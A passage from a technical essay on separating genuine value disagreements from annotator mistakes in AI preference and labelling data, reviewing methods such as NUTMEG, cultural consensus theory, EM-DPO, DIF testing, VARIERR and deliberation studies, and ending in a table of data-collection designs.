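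Even so, NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority, and that accuracy fell by 4.2% on average as carelessness rose from 0% to 25%. The main problem is a shortage of minority votes. With five randomly chosen annotators per item, about a third of items get no minority vote and another 42% get only one. When an item has none, NUTMEG finds other items that the majority gave the same label and averages the minority's labels for them. If the groups usually agree, the result is the majority's label, so NUTMEG will miss any real disagreement on these items.

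NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between the groups when it was rare and underestimated it when it was nearly universal. Ivey and colleagues attribute this to the influence of stray votes at the extremes. Suppose the method gets 10% of the minority's labels wrong and all of the majority's right. Its estimated disagreement rate will be 10% if the groups truly agree on everything and 90% if they disagree on everything. At a true rate of 50%, the errors cancel out.

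In a second simulation, annotators were careless 10% of the time on average and the groups disagreed on 20% of items. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five votes per item were enough for NUTMEG to get 92% of the minority's labels right. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy took more than fifteen votes. Five votes in the first case and fifteen in the second both include 1.5 minority votes on average, so deliberately recruiting minority annotators takes far fewer votes than collecting more from everyone. Copying the majority's labels would be right for the minority 80% of the time, so NUTMEG cut the errors from 20% to 8%.

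Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data from POPQUORN, which contains ratings of politeness and offensiveness along with annotators' demographics. They ran NUTMEG separately for gender, age, race and education, excluding groups that supplied 5% or less of the labels. They then trained classifiers on the output and compared the predictions with labels from new annotators in each group. For politeness, these classifiers matched the groups' labels better than classifiers trained on individual votes, majority labels or MACE's output. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others. The new annotators' labels also contain slips, so a closer match doesn't directly establish that NUTMEG removed slips and kept values.

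Ivey and colleagues suggest that offensiveness ratings don't vary systematically between groups, but *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a notable link between these ratings and annotators' age and occupation. The group differences may be real but small compared with the differences within each group.

### Testing for a single set of answers

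Before splitting annotators into groups, a developer may want to know whether they all share one set of answers. Anthropologists have a test for this. They often don't know the right answers to their questions about a culture, or which of their informants know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed estimating both from how often informants agree, an approach called cultural consensus theory. It assumes that there is one correct set of answers and that informants answer independently. Informant i knows the answer to any question with probability D_i and otherwise guesses. If there are two possible answers, the share of questions on which informants i and j match is

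$$M_{ij} = D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2M_{ij}-1 = D_iD_j$$

Three informants are enough to solve for each D. If the values of 2M − 1 are 0.72 for informants 1 and 2, 0.54 for 1 and 3, and 0.48 for 2 and 3, then D₁ is √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9. The other two are 0.8 and 0.6. In a quiz with 41 students and 40 true-or-false questions, the estimates of competence had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The method also inferred the right answer to every question except one, where most of the students believed a false claim that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

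If there is only one set of answers, a single pattern should explain nearly all of the agreement between informants. Each pattern's strength is called its eigenvalue, and a common rule of thumb requires the largest eigenvalue to be at least three times the next. Romney and colleagues also require every informant to have a positive score on the main pattern, because nobody can have negative knowledge.

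They applied the test to informants in Guatemala who had sorted 27 diseases. When the informants sorted the diseases by whether they were contagious, the two strongest patterns explained 69% and 8% of the variance, so the answers passed. When they sorted the diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores. The answers of the other 12 also failed the test, so there was no evidence that those 12 shared a culture of their own. A failed test therefore doesn't show that people divide into two groups, or into groups at all.

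A ratio below 3 between the two largest eigenvalues doesn't rule out a single set of correct answers. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports this ratio for eight sets of judgments. Four of the ratios were below 3, including two from quizzes about state capitals.

Passing the test is weak evidence too. Suppose 70 annotators share one viewpoint and 30 share another, and all are equally consistent. Without chance variation, only two eigenvalues can be nonzero. The table shows each as a percentage of their sum.

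| Items on which the camps disagree | Largest eigenvalue | Other eigenvalue | Ratio | The thirty's scores on the main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | Positive |
| 35% | 74% | 26% | 2.9 | Positive |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | Zero |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | – | Negative |

A developer who relied on this test would miss thirty people who consistently disagree with the majority on a fifth of the items. Two camps that disagree on everything also produce a single pattern, because one camp's answers are the reverse of the other's, and only the negative scores show that there are two camps. Romney and colleagues limit the theory to shared knowledge and say that preferences need other models.

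Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, allow for several sets of answers. Let X_i be the answers that informant i gives and T_i the consensus of that informant's culture. They prove that the correlation between two informants' answers is

$$\rho(X_i,X_j) = \rho(X_i,T_i)\,\rho(X_j,T_j)\,\rho(T_i,T_j)$$

If both informants belong to the same culture, the last term is 1 and the formula reduces to the original theory. When the informants come from more than one culture, several large eigenvalues usually appear. Simulated data with three cultures produced three, and the model can then assign each informant to a culture. Two cultures with opposite answers still produce only one large eigenvalue, because the last term is −1 for any pair of informants from different cultures.

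Chew and colleagues propose a related test for datasets in which annotators judge whether each other's labels are valid. Their model splits the variation in these judgments into effects of the item, the labeler, the judge, and the pair of labeler and judge. If most of the variation comes from the items, annotators probably share one standard and find some items difficult. A large pair effect means certain people keep accepting each other's labels, as you would expect if they share a viewpoint.

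### Schools of thought

Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, tried to recognise careless workers without assuming one correct answer per task. Their method groups similar answers to each task and estimates the size of the group that each worker's answer belongs to. It assumes that

$$\text{group size} \approx \text{worker's reliability} \times \text{task's clarity}$$

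Reliable workers tend to agree with many others, and a clear task produces a few large groups. The method finds the reliability and clarity values that best reproduce the whole table of group sizes.

This rule penalises minorities. Suppose 70 annotators always put safety first and 30 always put wishes first. Each minority annotator is always in the group of 30, so their reliability is only 43% of the majority's. Someone who flips a coin is in the group of 70 half the time and the group of 30 the other half, an average of 50. That makes the coin-flipper's reliability 71% of the majority's, well above that of people with a consistent minority view.

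Tian and Zhu address this by combining several questions into one task. Five dilemmas with two responses each allow 32 combinations of answers. The camps still form groups of 70 and 30, but a worker who answers at random rarely matches either camp and ends up in a group of about 4 on average. This separates the minority from careless workers, but the minority's reliability score is still less than half the majority's.

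In their experiment, 402 workers did nine tasks, including finding objects in pictures, counting objects and choosing the six most beautiful images out of twelve. Workers who scored as reliable on the other tasks gave more consistent answers on the counting tasks. The ten most reliable workers' counts averaged 65, 5, 8 and 26, and the correct counts were 65, 5, 8 and 27.

The count of 65 was for a picture of human-shaped drawings. A small group of workers answered zero, presumably because they didn't think the drawings were humans. Tian and Zhu's method always ranks them below the workers who answered 65, because their group is smaller. This helps recover the intended answer here, but the method would also rank a small group lower if it had a reasonable reading of a value question. In the beauty tasks, nearly everyone made a different selection, so there were hardly any groups to find.

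### Finding groups while training a model

A developer who doesn't know the groups in advance can infer them from the votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree, whereas earlier work grouped them by culture or demographics. EM-DPO, from Chidambaram and colleagues, finds clusters of annotators and trains a language model for each at the same time. The developer chooses the number of clusters, K, and makes K slightly different copies of the starting model, because identical copies would receive identical training. The method then alternates between two steps.

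In the first, it calculates how well each model k explains all the votes of annotator i. If η_k is the current size of cluster k and P_k(v) is the probability that model k gives to vote v, the annotator's degree of membership in the cluster is

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_{v} P_k(v)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_{v} P_\ell(v)}$$

In the second step, it retrains every model on everyone's votes, weighting annotator i's votes by γ_ik for model k. Each cluster's new size is the average of γ_ik over all annotators.

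Multiplying the probabilities of an annotator's choices lets weak evidence accumulate. Suppose two clusters are equally large, and one cluster's model gives each of the annotator's choices a probability of 60% while the other's gives it 40%. The annotator's weight in the better-fitting cluster is 60% after one choice and 88% after five. The approach assumes that viewpoints fall into a limited number of types and that annotators with different viewpoints see the same mix of prompts.

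Unlike NUTMEG, EM-DPO does not score each annotator's competence. Someone who chooses at random will tend to end up in the cluster whose model makes the least confident predictions, and that cluster may then consist largely of careless annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues then combine the models into one that minimizes the largest loss to any cluster, regardless of the cluster's size. A cluster formed around a shared mistake could therefore influence the final model as much as one formed around a shared value.

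### When the groups don't match the viewpoints

Groups that a developer chooses in advance may have little to do with the viewpoints that divide people. Suppose the developer groups annotators by age, but 30% of each age group would respect the father's wishes. NUTMEG would infer that A is the true label for both groups and treat all thirty dissenters as careless on this item, just as it would if the data weren't split by age.

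Even a well-chosen group can contain a minority. If 80% of a religious community favour B, the community's label will be B, and the method will count the 20% who favour A as careless. This can happen even when most annotators outside the community also favour A. Dividing the community further would help only if the developer knew how to divide it, and each new group would have fewer votes per item.

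Demographic traits often predict little about individual answers, although this depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* found a strong demographic signal in ratings of toxicity, politeness and doctor-patient communication, but a weak one in ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations. In PluriHarms, annotators' traits explained little of the variance in harm ratings. Xu and Jurgens report that demographics don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are.

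Associations were also small in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which had people label harmful posts about US elections. The link between political ideology and labelling a post as hate speech had a Cramér's V of 0.17, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). If two groups were the same size and half of all people chose the label, that would mean 58.5% of one group chose it and 41.5% of the other did. Guessing a person's answer from their group would then be right 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

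Disagreement that demographics don't explain isn't necessarily noise. Suppose two equally large groups answer the care-home question, with 80% choosing A in one and 60% in the other, and everyone would give the same answer if asked again. The groups' average leans are 0.6 and 0.2, so the variance between groups is 0.04. The persistent disagreement τ is 0.84. The gap of 20 percentage points between the groups therefore accounts for less than 5% of the stable disagreement, and the rest is within the groups.

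Pooled results can hide differences that matter to particular groups. Omar and colleagues used DICES-350, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, to test whether an AI model could replace one of three human annotators without much reducing their agreement. Four models passed when annotators came from the whole pool. When the test was repeated within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A model can fail in a small group because the estimate is less certain there, so this doesn't prove that the three models conflict with Latinx annotators' values. But a developer who looked only at the pooled result would have had no reason to check for such a conflict.

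Group labels are also a poor substitute for individual identities. If the developer in the example knows each voter's group but has only one vote from each person, τ could be anything from 0.04, which is how much the groups differ, to 0.84. It is 0.04 if people within each group are all alike and waver between A and B, and 0.84 if nobody wavers.

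## Telling a value difference from a stable error

Suppose 25 of 100 annotators favour B on the care-home question. Repeating the question can show that they will keep favouring it, but not why. Only ten of them are making a principled minority judgment, because they care more about the father's freedom than about his safety. Of the other 15, six took "better" to mean gentler in tone, five wrongly think the law forbids the move, and four always pick the longer response, which here is B.

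An annotator's votes on other items help explain why they chose a particular answer. People who look for a gentle tone will also pick gentle answers about tax returns, and people who like length will pick long answers about anything. If a developer varies tone, length, legal risk and respect for wishes independently, enough votes from one annotator will show which of these features that person follows. The votes won't show whether following it is a mistake, because some people choose long answers for the detail, while others stop reading halfway and take length as a sign of effort.

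### When annotators answer different questions

Psychologists who design tests distinguish a construct, the trait they want to measure, from an indicator, the question they use to measure it. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If θ is the trait, G the group and Y the answer, this means

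$$P(Y \mid \theta, G) = P(Y \mid \theta)$$

The different readings of "helpful" violate this condition. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every retest.

A standard test for invariance looks for differential item functioning (DIF) by comparing people from different groups who gave similar answers to other questions. In the invented example below, two groups of 100 annotators judged a set of dilemmas. The rows sort them by how often they put wishes first on the other dilemmas, and the columns show how many chose B on the care-home question. Group 2 appears twice, once for a version of the question that works the same way in both groups and once for a version that doesn't.

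| Wishes-first choices on other dilemmas | Group 1 | Group 2, no DIF | Group 2, DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 6 of 60 | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| About half | 15 of 30 | 20 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Most | 9 of 10 | 36 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Everyone | 30% | 58% | 77% |

Without DIF, the groups still differ by 28 percentage points, but only because more people in group 2 generally put wishes first. Within each row, the two groups choose B equally often. With DIF, people who have similar records on the other dilemmas answer this one differently. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the rows into one odds ratio:

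$$\frac{\sum_k b_{2k}\,a_{1k}/n_k}{\sum_k a_{2k}\,b_{1k}/n_k}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of people choosing A and B in each group, k is the row, and n is the total number of people in the row. The ratio is 1 without DIF and about 4 with it. In the case with DIF, the odds of choosing B are about four times as high in group 2 as among comparable people in group 1.

The ratio gives a developer reason to examine the item, but it doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the translation for group 2 makes a care home sound like a locked ward, or a false belief about the law is common in that group. Alternatively, group 2 might have a real conviction about what children owe their fathers, which the other dilemmas didn't involve.

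DIF testing also needs other items that work the same way in both groups. If everyone in group 2 reads "better" as "gentler", and the gentler response is usually the one that respects people's wishes, their answers to the other dilemmas will shift along with their answers to this one, and the test may find nothing.

The same approach can compare annotators instead of items. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. This finding is consistent with two explanations. These annotators may recognise insults that other people miss, in which case the other annotators are making the errors, or they may have a lower threshold for calling something hateful.

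A developer can split annotators at random instead of relying on existing groups. One half could be asked to choose the "more helpful" response and the other half the response with "more useful information". Random assignment makes the two halves' values equal on average, so a difference in their votes that is too large for chance must come from the wording. If response B's share falls from 30% under the first wording to 20% under the second, at least a third of its votes under the first wording depended on how annotators read the question.

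Rewriting a question until everyone agrees can produce labels that no longer match how people understand the concept, though. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at UCLA classified television programmes by how violent they were, with a strong focus on getting annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept. For subjective tasks, Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on people's ordinary understanding of a concept and running a small pilot to see which disagreements a clearer task removes.

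### Why choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no analysis of behaviour can solve this problem without further assumptions. They describe a person in two parts. A reward function R records how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skills, biases and bad habits. The behaviour itself, π, is what the person would do in every possible situation. Even an observer who knows π completely must still find a planner and a reward function such that

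$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function at all can satisfy this equation, because a planner could produce π whatever the reward. For an annotator who always chooses the response that respects people's wishes, at least four explanations fit:

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| To see people's wishes respected | Picks the response they want |
| To see people's wishes overridden | Always picks the response they don't want |
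| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
| To make exactly these choices | Picks the response they want |

The reversal in the second row works for any planner p and reward R. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its opposite. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so someone who pursues a goal well behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible.

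Scientists often use Occam's razor to choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The last two need little more than a description of π, which every explanation must generate anyway. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify biases in detail. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each effect.

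Much of this applies to annotation. The same reversal lets the Dawid–Skene model treat either the seventy or the thirty as always right. The theorem also covers other kinds of answer, because π includes behaviour in every situation. Writing an explanation is also behaviour, and annotators could be insincere or mistaken about their own motives.

But the theorem only rules out conclusions drawn without assumptions about how people choose, and modest assumptions help a lot in telling values from errors. If people usually choose what they want on easy questions they understand, the reversed annotator becomes implausible. If nobody intrinsically prefers the response on the left, consistently clicking left is a habit. And if explanations are mostly sincere, an annotator who writes that the law forbids the move has revealed a false belief.

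Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They note that people routinely judge what others want and where they act irrationally, and that these judgments often agree, so people must already share some normative assumptions. Behaviour alone can't confirm these assumptions, so developers have good reason to publish the ones a dataset relies on. Cases are difficult when people don't share an assumption, such as whether a liking for long answers is a taste or a bias.

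### What annotators disagree about in preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common source of disagreement in the two preference datasets they examined, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They read 100 comparisons that divided annotators in each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new comparisons per dataset and agreed moderately well on the exact set of causes for each comparison, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

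| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because of limited capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
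| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a comparison can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Most of the causes concern style. In HelpSteer2, hardly any of the disagreement was about whether a model should refuse. In both datasets, a fifth of the comparisons had prompts with more than one valid interpretation, and personalising a model to each annotator would make little sense for those.

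Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not from annotators' errors, but their evidence against annotator error is weak. The errors in the last row are mistakes in the AI responses, which annotators may overlook or take more or less seriously. The list has no category for an annotator's slip, and the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking annotators for their reasons. In one of their examples, the vote split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Length is an obvious explanation, but it would look just as obvious if the dissenter had clicked the wrong button.

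Asking annotators directly about an item can help. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of toxicity labels, tested many annotator characteristics, including demographics and general attitudes. It found that the only ones that predicted labels in all three splits of the data were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the particular post and whether they thought it should come down. Asking these questions is close to asking for the toxicity label again, so the answers are less useful for explaining labels than for predicting them.

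### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed the *VARIERR NLI* study to separate errors from legitimate variation. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a second statement is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral). Four annotators trained in computational linguistics labeled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give an item several labels but had to explain each one in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations.

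At least a month later, the same four people saw all the anonymized explanations for each item, including their own, and made 7,732 judgments about whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it approved their own explanation in this second round.

On a second look, annotators failed to approve 221 of their own explanations (11.4%), and 129 of the 878 different labels (14.7%) counted as errors. The error rate was 25% for contradiction and 20% for entailment, but only 6% for neutral. After the errors were removed, items still had 1.5 labels on average, down from 1.76, so most of the variation remained. The items were unusually divisive, so these rates would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset. The four annotators each spent about 41 hours on the work, or roughly 20 minutes per item combined.

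Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well other methods could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100 if every error comes before every valid label and about 14.7 for a random order.

| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 14.7 |
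| Datamaps (labels a model finds improbable during training) | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4, with the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Least approval from the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

Datamaps works much like the loss-based filters that many developers use, and it did only somewhat better than chance. Ranking labels by how few of the four annotators chose them worked better, but someone still stood by 58 of the 100 labels this method ranked as most suspicious. The best method combined the two, using Datamaps to break ties between labels with the same number of votes, which raised average precision to 50.4.

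This procedure is close to a direct test for slips. An annotator who wrote that the father's safety comes first but clicked B would notice the mismatch. An annotator who wrote that the law forbids the move would approve the explanation again, so self-judgment wouldn't catch the error, but a developer who reads the explanation can see the false belief. Developers can therefore use the explanations to distinguish stable causes that look the same in the yes-or-no verdicts.

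Annotators saw their colleagues' reasons beside their own during the second look, so their second judgments weren't independent. Someone who withdraws a label may have noticed a mistake or been persuaded by a better argument. An annotator could also reject an explanation because it is clumsy while still believing the label.

### Letting language models write the explanations

To reduce the cost, *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2026) replaced the people with four open-weight language models. Each model wrote explanations for every label it could justify, then scored how well each explanation supported its label. A label counted as an error if all its scores fell below a threshold. On average, the models explained nearly all three possible labels per item, while the human annotators had explained 1.76.

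The best setup, in which the larger Llama model saw explanations from all four models before scoring its own, reached an average precision of 26.8. That is better than Datamaps but much worse than the human annotators did when judging each other. The models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

Zuo and colleagues also removed the errors from the original annotations, trained small models on the remaining labels, and compared the predictions with the votes of 100 crowdworkers on other items. Removing the labels that the language models had flagged improved the match on one measure, weighted F1, in all 24 tests, but removing the labels that annotators themselves had rejected made the match worse. Zuo and colleagues take this as a sign that model-based validation is useful in practice.

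That conclusion needs caution because removing the flagged labels made the match worse in 23 of the 24 tests on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full distribution of votes. The crowdworkers' votes also contain mistakes. If a label is a common mistake, removing it from the training data can move a model further from the crowd while making the data more accurate.

A model's verdict also can't show whether the annotator would withdraw the answer. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of models can produce label distributions similar to those of people, but that the models disagree in idiosyncratic ways and their explanations vary less in style. Zuo and colleagues warn that their method could marginalise minority perspectives.

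### Disputes that end and disputes that don't

Annotators can also explain themselves to each other. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 crowdworkers to judge whether product reviews were sarcastic and whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a place. For the second task, official guidelines gave the right answer. The researchers put workers in groups of three with one dissenter. After two rounds of text chat, each worker privately chose a final label or declared the case "irresolvable".

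Workers who settled a dispute often said that someone had pointed out an overlooked detail or a false assumption. Groups were less likely to agree if members blamed the dispute on a subjective case, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. If everyone in a group called the case subjective, the odds of agreement were about 88% lower than if nobody did. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. Once the analysis accounted for the reasons, sarcasm cases were no harder to resolve than factual ones. The reason for a particular dispute therefore seems more informative than whether the task is subjective.

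Resolved disputes are evidence about errors only if dissenters didn't simply give in to the majority, and two findings suggest they didn't. Discussion made workers more accurate on the factual task, but seeing how others had voted, without discussion, had no detectable effect. That comparison group had only 26 people, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Lone dissenters facing two opponents were also less likely to end up in agreement than people in one-against-one groups, whereas social pressure should have made them more likely to agree. The one-against-one groups weren't a random sample, though, since they existed only because a third member had dropped out.

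Schaekermann and colleagues also tested for conformity directly, but their test is weak. Among groups that began two against one, they found no significant difference between how often the group adopted the majority's answer and how often it did anything else, including failing to agree. If 68 of the 136 groups had sided with the majority, 60 had stayed divided and 8 had sided with the dissenter, the test would have shown no difference, even though the majority won 68 of the 76 resolved disputes. The researchers also offered a bonus when a whole group gave the correct answer, which rewarded agreement. Conformity probably doesn't explain most of the resolved cases, but it could explain some.

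Most disputes over facts end quickly. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, panels of radiologists resolved 88% of their disagreements about X-rays within two rounds of discussion. If people still disagree about the care-home question after agreeing on the facts and how to read the task, a difference in values becomes more likely.

A developer can use discussion without pressuring each annotator to give way to others. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) tests added context as a remedy for ambiguous items and deliberation as a remedy for disagreement. In the deliberation condition, one set of workers discussed items, the researchers turned the discussions into guidelines, and a new set of workers labelled items with those guidelines. On value questions, though, such guidelines could impose the first group's answer on the second.

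### Correcting a fact and asking again

If a vote might rest on a false belief, a developer can correct the belief and repeat the question. The developer also needs a control group, because some people change their answers without being corrected. Suppose 200 annotators have chosen B twice. A random half learns that the law permits the move, and the other half reads an irrelevant fact of the same length. If 35 of the 100 informed annotators switch to A and 10 of the other 100 do, the correction changed about 25 votes. The developer can't tell which 25, but if the correction pushes nobody towards B, there is about a 71% chance (25/35) that any given informed annotator who switched did so because of it.

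A poker example in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows why this works. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his cards are better. These opposite motives both lead her to call. If Alice learned that Bob had the stronger hand, she would fold if she wanted the money and call if she wanted him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we could tell her motives apart this way in practice, but they add that doing so relies on normative assumptions, in this case that Alice acts sensibly on what she knows.

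People who keep voting for B may not believe the correction, so the developer should ask what they now think the law says. Others may have mentioned the law but also had other reasons. The developer should also check and correct what people who chose A believe about the law, since some may wrongly think that a person with early dementia has no legal right to decide. If the developer corrects only the dissenters, votes can only move towards the majority.

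This design works best for facts that nobody seriously disputes. Whether the father would be happier in the care home is a prediction, and a developer who presents one answer as the truth may be taking a side.

### Asking for predictions of other people's answers

Annotators can also estimate how others will vote. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. In their best-known example, the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes and expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, even if it loses the vote.

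In the care-home question, suppose the seventy people who choose A predict on average that 85% will choose A, and the thirty who choose B predict that 75% will choose A. The average prediction is then 82% for A and 18% for B. B gets 30%, more than predicted, so the method would declare B correct. That makes sense only if there is a correct answer and the minority has information that the majority lacks. On a value question, the same numbers could mean that people underestimate how many others put freedom first.

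Predictions may still help identify slips. Someone who meant to click A will usually expect to be with the majority, while a principled dissenter may know that their view is unusual. In the example of camps with slips, people who favour B cast 22.5 of the thirty votes for it and the other 7.5 are slips. Suppose 60% of those who favour B expect to be in the minority, but only 10% of those who slipped do. A vote for B from someone who expects to be in the minority would then have a 95% chance of being intended, compared with 57% for a vote from someone who doesn't.

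Real annotators may be much less aware of how unusual their views are. Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers before the discussion whether most people would agree with them, about half would, or most would disagree. Workers predicted that most would disagree less than 1% of the time. They predicted whether a case would be divisive with 61% accuracy on the factual task, where chance is 50%, and did no better than chance on sarcasm. Predictions also can't separate values from beliefs, because someone with a false belief about the law may know that most people don't share it.

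### Is an annotator's own verdict the right test?

Weber-Genzel et al. let annotators decide which of their own labels were errors. This helps minority views, because no label is rejected merely for being outnumbered. The other annotators were stricter. When a label's explanation needed approval from at least two of the three other annotators, 332 explanations failed, compared with 221 when annotators judged their own. The difference was largest for neutral labels, where the other annotators rejected 92 explanations that the annotators who wrote them upheld. If those writers had a defensible reading of the text, a test based on the other annotators' judgments would have discarded it.

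Annotators can also reject their own valid labels. One premise stated that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators had to judge the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction because the text mentioned cents and not dollars, but later rejected that explanation, although two colleagues accepted it. By the study's definition, the label is an error. The annotator seems right to have changed their mind, since the premise gives no maximum price, but a less confident person might withdraw a good answer in the same way.

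Armstrong and Mindermann object more generally to relying on people's assessments of their own rationality. People tend to overlook their own biases, and their assessments vary between cultures and can change with the order of questions. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known decision problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An annotator's verdict therefore depends partly on when and how someone asks for it.

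A defender of self-endorsement can accept all this and still argue that the alternative is to give someone else authority over what the annotator values. Asking for the verdict more than once, in private, with the questions in a different order, would deal with passing influences but not with confident mistakes. Of the 25 stable B voters at the start of this section, the five with the false belief about the law would endorse their answer every time until someone corrected them. The six who judged tone would endorse theirs too, and only their explanations or a reworded question would reveal that they had read the question differently.

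The four annotators who always pick the longer response are the hardest to classify. If asked why, they might sincerely cite the father's freedom, because the longer response argued for it. A developer could show them a pair in which the longer response puts safety first and see whether they pick it. If they do, and they still endorse both choices after learning that they always pick the longer response, their preference for length is a value by the self-endorsement test. To call it a bias, the developer would need a reason other than the annotators' own judgment.

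## Choosing a data collection design and its size

Few developers can afford every method described so far, so the choice depends on what they need to decide. Repeating the care-home question shows whether the thirty dissenters would vote the same way again. To learn whether they misunderstand the law, a developer needs to ask for explanations, because people with a false belief can give the same answer every time.

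| Design | What it separates | What it assumes | Cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More annotators | A real split from an accident of who voted; on factual items, slips from the true answer | Independent errors and, for estimating slips, one true answer per item | One judgment each | Some annotators' estimated error rates exceed 50% |
| Repeats | Stable differences from wavering and slips | People neither remember their first answer nor change their minds | One judgment each, plus a second session | The estimate of τ is negative, or self-agreement keeps falling as the delay grows |
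| Abstention | Having no preference from favouring A or B | People abstain only when they have no preference | Almost nothing, but fewer votes for A or B | The same few people abstain on everything, even easy items |
| Three options | Opposed camps from indifference | People waver on each response separately | A third response to write and read | A reworded copy of one response takes votes mainly from the original |
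| Annotator identity | A recurring viewpoint from an isolated slip | One viewpoint governs a person's answers to related items | Many items per person, and privacy safeguards | Groups that fit half of the items don't predict votes on the other half |
| Explanations | Values from false beliefs and misreadings | People know their reasons and report them honestly | About 20 minutes of annotators' time per item in the VARIERR study | People's reasons don't predict their choices on new pairs that test those reasons |
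| Deliberation | Disputes about facts or wording from lasting ones | Arguments change minds, and social pressure doesn't | Several people online at the same time | Dissenters return to their first answer in a later private vote |

Ratings on separate criteria are a cheaper substitute for written explanations. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study evaluators who score several criteria and also give an overall score, as peer reviewers do. They assume only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. An annotator could rate both care-home responses for safety and for respect for the father's wishes before choosing. Someone who rates A higher on both and then votes for B has probably made a mistake or cares about something that wasn't on the form. This test doesn't require fixed weights for the criteria, which people often don't have. Kitch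 and Shah cite a study of kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

They also suggest flagging evaluations that depart from the usual way of combining the criteria. In a simplified model of the 2026 reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference, nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the criteria in the usual way. A developer should ask the annotator about each flagged evaluation. Someone who rates A higher for safety and B higher for respect, then votes for B, may give respect more weight than most people do. Changing that vote would erase the viewpoint the developer wants to find.

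### How many repeats are enough

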